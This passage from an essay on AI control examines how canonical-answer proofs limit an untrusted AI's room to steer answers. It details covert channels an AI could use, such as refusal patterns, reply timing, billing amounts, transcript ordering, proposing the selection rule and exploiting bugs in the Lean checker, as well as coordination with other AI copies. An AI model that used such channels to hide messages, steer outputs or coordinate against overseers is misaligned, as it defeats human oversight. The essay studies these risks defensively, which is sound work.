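A less demanding aim is to let the AI choose from a short list of acceptable answers. *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms* (Goldreich, 2025) studies algorithms that have a fixed set of at most m valid answers for each question and must return one of them with probability at least (m + 1)/(m + 2). With m = 1 this is the usual 2/3. With m = 2 it is 3/4, so at least one of the two valid answers has probability 3/8 or more, while no invalid answer has probability above 1/4. Someone who runs the algorithm enough times can therefore find a valid answer by counting how often each one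 appears.

Allowing even a second answer can greatly reduce how much data an algorithm must read. Suppose the task is to estimate the average of a huge list of numbers between 0 and 1, to the nearest tenth. A modest random sample, whose size doesn't depend on the list's length, gives a good estimate. If the true average is 0.45, though, some samples will give estimates that round to 0.4 and others to 0.5. Such a sample is enough if the algorithm may give either answer, but an algorithm that must always give the same one has to read a number of entries that grows as a power of the list's length.

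Goldreich's algorithms follow their instructions, so these results don't directly cover an untrusted AI. If a protocol left an AI a choice of m answers, that choice could carry log₂ m bits per question. The results surveyed by Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra suggest that written proofs probably can't enforce even a short list of allowed answers for every problem in NP.

The bits need not add up over many questions. A hundred questions with two acceptable answers each would normally allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or 100 bits. Goldreich shows how to reduce this to 101 combinations, or less than seven bits, if the questions are fixed in advance. In general, t questions with m acceptable answers each can be reduced to t(m − 1) + 1 combinations.

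Averages can be handled by adding the same small random shift to every estimate before rounding. Suppose three averages are 0.41, 0.42 and 0.44, the shift is between 0 and 0.05, and results are rounded to the nearest tenth. As the shift grows, 0.44 is the first to round up to 0.5, followed by 0.42 and then 0.41, so only four combinations of rounded values are possible instead of eight. In a protocol with an AI, the verifier could choose the shift. If the AI also had to prove that its estimates were accurate, it would have almost no influence over the rounded values.

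Goldreich also relates these algorithms to a method in which one program produces a hint of ℓ bits and another expands it into a full answer, so at most 2^ℓ answers are possible. If an AI supplied the hint and a trusted program expanded it, the AI would have at most ℓ bits of choice, however long the answer was.

However, a verifier with short hints hardly needs the AI. With 20-bit hints, it could try all of the roughly one million hints in order and release the first answer that passed its check. At one second per hint, this would take at most about 12 days, and the answer would be canonical. With 50-bit hints, the same search could take 36 million years, so the AI would be useful again, but 50 bits would be plenty for it to steer the answer.

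The risk of letting the AI choose also depends on how much the possible answers differ. A choice between averages of 0.4 and 0.5 is probably harmless, but a choice between a sound program and one with a back door is not.

### Rewriting answers into a normal form

Trusted software can remove many differences between answers without any proof from the AI. For code, it could delete the comments, standardise the spacing and rename the variables in order of appearance. The lines `total = price * count` and `x = a * b` would both become `v1 = v2 * v3`. If a program has 40 variables and the AI picks each name from 1,000 plausible ones, the names alone can carry nearly 400 bits of information, all of which renaming removes.

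The verifier should check the rewritten program, not the original, because the rewriting software could introduce a mistake. Rewriting also removes the comments, which may be the part people most wanted to read.

For some kinds of answer, the normal form is complete, so rewriting makes the answer canonical. Any fraction can be reduced to lowest terms, and the final step of the main graph isomorphism protocol turns any of the eight isomorphisms between two squares into ACBD. Programs in general have no computable normal form of this kind, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same way. The software might rewrite `price * count` and `count * price` to the same form, but it can't do this for every pair of equivalent methods.

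Rewriting does little against steering, because a normal form has to preserve differences in how programs behave, and that includes flaws that affect behavior. For example, renaming the variables in the login program that stops at the first wrong character doesn't remove its weakness.

Rewriting could, however, make random constraints practical. If an AI can write 1,024 programs that differ in substance, and also has 1,000 bits of freedom in spacing and names, isolating one answer would take about 1,010 constraints. Once rewriting removes the freedom in spacing and names, 10 or 11 constraints are enough, and the AI can find any programs that satisfy them by testing all 1,024. When only one program satisfies them, the verifier's coin flips have determined whether the answer contains a flaw.

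This works only if the verifier knows roughly how many programs the AI could have written. If there were actually a million, ten constraints would leave the AI about 1,000 to choose from. The verifier also can't tell whether the AI has no program to offer or is withholding a sound one in the hope that the next set of constraints will allow a flawed one. If half of the programs have the flaw, the AI would have to withhold only one sound program on average before it could submit a flawed one.

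## What influence remains when the answer is fixed?

When a pseudodeterministic proof works, the AI can get only one answer released, so its choice among valid answers carries zero bits. It still decides whether to cooperate, how fast to reply and which messages to send to the verifier. If it finds a bug in the verifier or can influence the rule that picks the canonical answer, it may again be able to choose among valid answers.

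### Refusing to answer

Any AI can force a refusal by sending nonsense. Over 1,000 questions, it can use the pattern of answers and refusals to send up to 1,000 bits to an observer who sees that pattern, enough for a message of 125 characters, even though every released answer is canonical.

People can cut this to about 10 bits by ending the session at the first refusal. The session then has 1,001 possible outcomes, since it can end at any of the 1,000 questions or run to the end, and log₂ 1,001 is just under 10. The limit holds even if people choose each question after reading the earlier answers, because the AI controls only where the session stops.

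Ending the session at the first refusal also cuts off an honest AI that sometimes fails. If it can't prove the canonical answer to one question in 100, it will answer about 99 questions on average before it fails, and its chance of completing all 1,000 is about one in 23,000. Ending the session at the tenth refusal would allow more honest failures, but it would let through about 78 bits. The verifier could instead hold back every answer until all 1,000 are ready, then release all of them or none. That would let through one bit, but a single honest failure would leave people with no answers.

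An AI can also influence people by refusing to answer. Suppose people ask for the first input that makes a program crash, and the AI's goal is to keep them using the program. It can't give a different input, but it can refuse, and they may take the refusal as a sign that the program doesn't crash. To prevent this, they can decide in advance to respond to any refusal in a way that doesn't serve the AI's goal, such as not using the program. It also helps if the verifier accepts proofs that no valid answer exists, because people can then require a proof that no input crashes the program instead of inferring it from a refusal.

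### Timing and the size of the bill

An AI that can delay its replies can send information through the delay. If an observer can time an answer to the nearest millisecond within a ten-minute window, the AI can choose among 600,000 distinguishable moments, which is about 19 bits per answer.

The remedy is for people to set each result's release time before the AI sees the question, as Christiano's filter did with its ten-minute wait. If the answer isn't ready by then, the verifier refuses. Releasing each answer on the next full hour after it is ready would not be enough, because the AI could still choose among 24 release times over a day, which amounts to 4.6 bits. Fixed times also make people wait longer, since if most answers take one minute but a few take nine, a ten-minute slot delays most of them by nine minutes.

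Other measurable quantities need the same treatment. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) recalls Butler Lampson's 1973 example of a program that processes a customer's confidential data and whose owner receives a copy of the bill. The program can encode some of the data in the exact amount billed. In simple cases the customer can prevent this by calculating the bill, which the owner then accepts or rejects. An AI service that charges by computation has the same weakness, which a flat price per question would remove.

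### Free choices in the transcript

The definition of a pseudodeterministic proof fixes the answer but not the messages that lead to it. In the main graph isomorphism protocol, for example, the AI can open with any of the eight isomorphisms between the two squares, and the verifier converts it into ACBD. Anyone who reads the transcript still learns three bits that the AI chose. In linear programming, if the list of limits contains the same limit twice, the AI can divide the dual price between the two copies however it likes.

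The 3-SUM protocol that uses no coin tosses gives the AI much more room to hide a message. For typical lists of a million numbers, the AI sends about a billion false positives, and the verifier accepts them in any order. Their order can carry about 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes, of hidden message in a 7.5-gigabyte list. The AI can also choose among tens of millions of suitable primes.

The verifier can easily remove both freedoms here by requiring the list in increasing order and choosing the prime itself. Before asking for the list, it can count the triples whose sum is a multiple of that prime and try another prime if there are too many. Once it has settled on a prime, only one complete list of false positives exists, and the AI has to send it.

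### Proofs with only one successful strategy

*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) introduced "unambiguous interactive proof" as a general name for a proof with this property, meaning that the prover has only one successful strategy. The definition covers yes-or-no questions and prescribes the prover's message at every point in the conversation. If the prover follows the prescription, the verifier always outputs the right verdict. If the prover departs from it in any round, the verifier outputs ⊥ with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds and even if the prover is defending a true claim.

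The sum-check protocol is unambiguous. For the earlier formula, "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", suppose the AI correctly claims that exactly one valid setting starts with 0. The honest first message is the expression x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. In arithmetic modulo 101, the same is true of 1 − x₂ and 99 other linear expressions. The AI could try to send six bits through its choice among these 101 expressions.

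Suppose the AI sends 1 − x₂ and the verifier then draws the number 5. The AI is committed to the value −4, but the true value is 5, so it has to defend a false claim for the rest of the conversation. Every false line with the right total meets the true line at 51, so the AI gets past this step only if the verifier draws 51, a 1 in 101 chance.

A larger prime can make that chance as small as anyone likes, but repeating the protocol can't. Although repetition makes it harder to get a false answer accepted, Reingold and colleagues point out that it doesn't help against a prover that deviates in only one run, which is all an AI needs to do to hide a message.

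Reingold and colleagues wanted unambiguity for speed, not secrecy. Their method cuts a long computation into pieces and checks all the pieces together. In the simplest version, the prover first sends a checksum of its proofs, which records whether each digit position contains an odd number of 1s across all the proofs. Only then does the prover learn which few digits of each proof the verifier will inspect. Suppose there are three pieces, two of them are true, and the proofs of those two are 1011 and 0110. If the checksum is 0001, the third proof can only be 1100, so a prover with a false claim about the third piece can't adapt its proof to the inspection. This works only if each true piece has exactly one acceptable proof.

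*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes the joint check more efficient. The result covers any yes-or-no computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory and takes up to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) steps, which is somewhat more than polynomial. The prover takes the computation's own running time multiplied by a polynomial in n. If people define the canonical answer as the output of a fixed program, the AI could in theory prove that output with no freedom to choose its messages.

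### Destroying the transcript

A much simpler remedy is to delete the transcript as soon as the verifier has released its answer. Unambiguous proofs need this too, at least after a refusal. The verifier will almost certainly catch an AI that deviates, but the AI's message is still in the transcript, where anyone who reads the failed run can see it.

Deletion also prevents anyone from later studying what the AI did, and anyone who doubts the result has to run the protocol again with the AI's help. Mathematicians would lose the proofs they want to read. Deletion must include logs and backups, because a copy that another AI can read defeats the purpose.

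### Bugs in the verifier

These remedies assume that the verifier works as designed. If a bug lets the AI prove a false statement, the AI can again choose any answer it likes and "prove" that no valid answer comes earlier. It may even get invalid answers released.

Developers fixed several such bugs in the proof checker Lean in 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a more serious flaw, which could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

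A fake proof exposed the more serious flaw. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about repeatedly halving and tripling whole numbers. The developers' account, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how it worked. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. An independently written checker, nanoda, did check that part, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the fake proof was in a form that passed both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

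Hindustan Times describes cross-checking between kernels, which protects against accidental bugs, but an untrusted AI could look for a different bug in each kernel and write one proof that exploits them all. Some checkers also share code or design. According to the developers, the checker lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because that part was a port of the original.

In August, Lean (2026) listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five also affected users of comparator. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a flaw outside the kernel can be enough to mislead people. Lean displayed a meaningless "proof" of the theorem as checked because a function that extracts parts of a text had a bug. The company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code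 review.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much better support than a single checker could give. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that by 22 November lean4lean had accepted every module and several separately developed systems had accepted the full export. Formally verified checkers such as con-leche and con-ron are a better defence against a hostile prover than a larger number of unverified ones.

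Some canonical-answer protocols need only a tiny verifier, which is easier to get right. A programmer could write the verifier for the hitting set protocol in a few dozen lines and prove it correct.

### Who chooses the rule?

Suppose an AI is trying to get the prime 151 released to people. It can't do this under the rule "smallest prime above 100", but if it may suggest the rule, it can propose "the middle one of the 21 primes between 100 and 200", which sounds just as neutral and selects 151.

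Bernstein, Chou and colleagues estimated how much freedom of this kind the designers of elliptic-curve standards have. Some designers had tried to show good faith by using a published recipe to derive their curves from constants such as π and e. But whoever writes the recipe has to choose the constant, the hash function that scrambles it, the way to turn its digits into bits, and so on. Ten plausible options at each of six steps would give a million possible recipes.

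The BADA55 study concluded that criteria like those of the Brainpool consortium would let an attacker exploit a secret weakness found in only one curve in a million, which amounts to about 20 bits of choice. For criteria like those behind a set of curves from Microsoft, the figure was one in 100,000, or about 17 bits. The study's nickname comes from the curves it produced as a demonstration, which have the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in their coefficients.

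An AI gains less from choosing a rule if it chooses before it knows the questions, because a rule that answers one question conveniently also answers others in ways the AI didn't plan. The danger is greatest when it is obvious in advance which question will matter.

The way people write down the question affects which answer comes first, just as the rule does. With the variables in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the first valid setting of the example formula makes x₁ false and the other two true. With the order x₂, x₃, x₁, the first valid setting makes x₁ true and the other two false. An AI that translates a loose question into a formula can therefore choose between these answers by how it numbers the variables.

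People should fix the rule and the translation without the AI's help. They can also choose the order at random after the question is final. The verifier tosses a coin for each position and publishes the results, and the canonical answer matches the coins wherever a valid answer allows it. If the coins are 1, 1, 0, the formula's canonical setting is 110. If they are 0, 1, 0, it is 011, and the AI has to prove that no valid setting starts with 010. Dictionary order requires the same kind of claims, so the proof takes about as much work.

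The draw is uneven because 011 is chosen whenever the first coin is 0, but nobody can be sure in advance of getting a particular answer from this formula. The verifier must not toss the coins again after a refusal, because the AI could then steer the result by refusing until a particular answer came up.

### When the canonical answer is harmful or useless

A proof that an answer comes first is not evidence that it is safe. If 5% of the valid answers are harmful and the rule is unrelated to harm, the canonical answer will be harmful about 5% of the time. This is a large improvement over a hostile AI that is free to choose, which would pick a harmful answer every time. But over 20 such questions, the chance of at least one harmful answer is still 64%. In Christiano's example of cancer cures, nearly all the cures might be deadly, so a canonical rule would hardly help.

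Some rules do make harm more likely. "Shortest program" favours programs that omit everything the specification doesn't demand, which often includes safety checks. For the login program, the shortest solution is probably a single line that compares the two passwords with the language's built-in equality test. In many languages that test stops at the first mismatch, which brings back the timing flaw.

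Other rules produce poor answers. The alphabetically first route under 200 kilometres may be 199 kilometres long even when a route of 120 kilometres exists, because alphabetical order does not depend on length. People could ask for the shortest route instead, but the AI would then have to prove that no shorter one exists.

People can also inspect the canonical answer before using it and, if they dislike it, ask for the next valid answer in the same order. This gives the AI no extra choice, because the next answer is as fixed as the first, but it depends on people recognising a harmful answer when they see it. If a computer can recognise the harm, people can instead add a condition to the specification that rules it out.

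### Do fewer bits mean less harm?

If people use canonical answers, stop at the first refusal, release results at fixed times and delete the transcripts, the AI can still convey about 10 bits for every 1,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give some reason to think so few bits could be safe. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people believe could not lead to its escape. One way to draw up the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

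The safety of this design depends on which answers are on the list. An oracle that picks one of a million harmless project names sends about 20 bits, while one that picks between "launch" and "don't launch" sends only one bit but could start a war. A canonical-answer protocol, by contrast, leaves the AI no choice of answer, but nobody has checked beforehand that the one permitted answer is safe.

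Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that individually safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but need ten bits to choose among 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can judge the result only after they have both halves, each oracle can supply half of a harmful ten-bit message. They should therefore check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. A single oracle that cares about its reward over many questions poses the same risk, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require it to care only about its next answer.

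An oracle restricted to a list of safe answers can still influence events. Suppose people ask which share will rise most next week, and investors rush to buy whichever share it names. Several answers could come true simply because the oracle gave them, so it would decide which company benefits. Armstrong and O'Rourke count questions like this among the worst to ask.

### Why one bit may be enough

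Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how much information leaks may not limit harm when the sender and the reader can both act strategically. Suppose a program processes a long medical record and can leak one bit to the program's owner. An ordinary program would not deliberately choose a damaging bit, but a strategic one can work out which yes-or-no fact would do the most harm, such as whether the patient has a particular diagnosis. If the owner can work out the same thing, they already know which question the bit answers, so one bit is enough to reveal the fact.

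A limit on leaked bits also limits harm, according to Schroeder de Witt, only if at least one of three things is true:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and reader lack the shared expectations they need to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

Ordinary limits can satisfy the last condition when harm requires many bits, as with copying a whole database, but rarely when harm depends on one fact. Learning a yes-or-no fact that was equally likely either way takes one bit, and a fact with a 1% chance of being true contains only about 0.08 bits on average. Ten bits, or even the one bit that remains when the verifier releases answers in a batch, is enough to reveal such a fact.

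Schroeder de Witt's note offers an argument, but no theorem or experiment. It supports its premise about shared expectations by citing studies in which language models settled on the same choice in coordination games. It doesn't test whether models would use a channel as narrow as a refusal.

It is also compatible with Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, because the length of the shortest dangerous message depends on the reader. An AI probably needs at least a few sentences, or several hundred bits, to talk a stranger into releasing it, but it may need only one bit to tell an accomplice who already knows the plan when to act.

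### Steering, coordination and messages to other AIs

Schroeder de Witt's argument is weakest when applied to steering within a single answer. A canonical-answer proof removes the AI's choice of answer, apart from the protocol's small chance of error. The AI can still block the answer, but it gains nothing by doing so if people have chosen a suitable response to refusals. Requiring a canonical answer protects against such steering much better than limiting the AI's choice to a few bits, since a single bit can decide whether a program has a hidden flaw.

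Coordination across answers is harder to rule out. An AI with a free choice could plant a small weakness in each of 100 programs so that the weaknesses do damage only in combination. Canonical answers prevent this, but if the session ends at the first refusal, the AI still chooses where it ends. Suppose answer 500 is the design of a machine and answer 501 reveals a fault in it. The AI can refuse question 501 and leave people with the design but no warning. People can prevent this by releasing all the answers as a batch or by waiting until the series is complete before acting on any of them.

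A small number of bits is least reassuring when the AI can use them to send messages to other AIs. Copies of the same model running elsewhere may each independently work out what a refusal would mean. The best protection is to keep other AIs from learning which questions the AI refused, but that is difficult if people publish the answers or give them to other AIs to use.

The verifier can also weaken the signal by withholding some results at random. If it withholds half of all completed batches, a refusal no longer shows what the AI did, and the channel carries at most 0.32 bits per batch. To reduce that limit below the 0.08 bits in the one-in-a-hundred fact, the verifier would have to withhold about six of every seven completed batches. Asking for a withheld batch again would undo this reduction, so people would have to do without those answers.

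The verifier could also use random refusals to test other AIs, by inserting refusals of its own and watching how those AIs react. Schroeder de Witt warns that overseers can't test AIs by posing as their accomplices if the AIs can authenticate their messages to one another, but a one-bit channel is too small to carry a signature.

None of this prevents AIs from coordinating without messages, as Yudkowsky suggested the AIs in Christiano's scheme might. Copies that reason the same way could all follow the same plan from the start. They would need messages only to share information the others lack, such as the contents of a confidential record or whether people have discovered a plot. An oracle that receives only a mathematical question has little such information to share.
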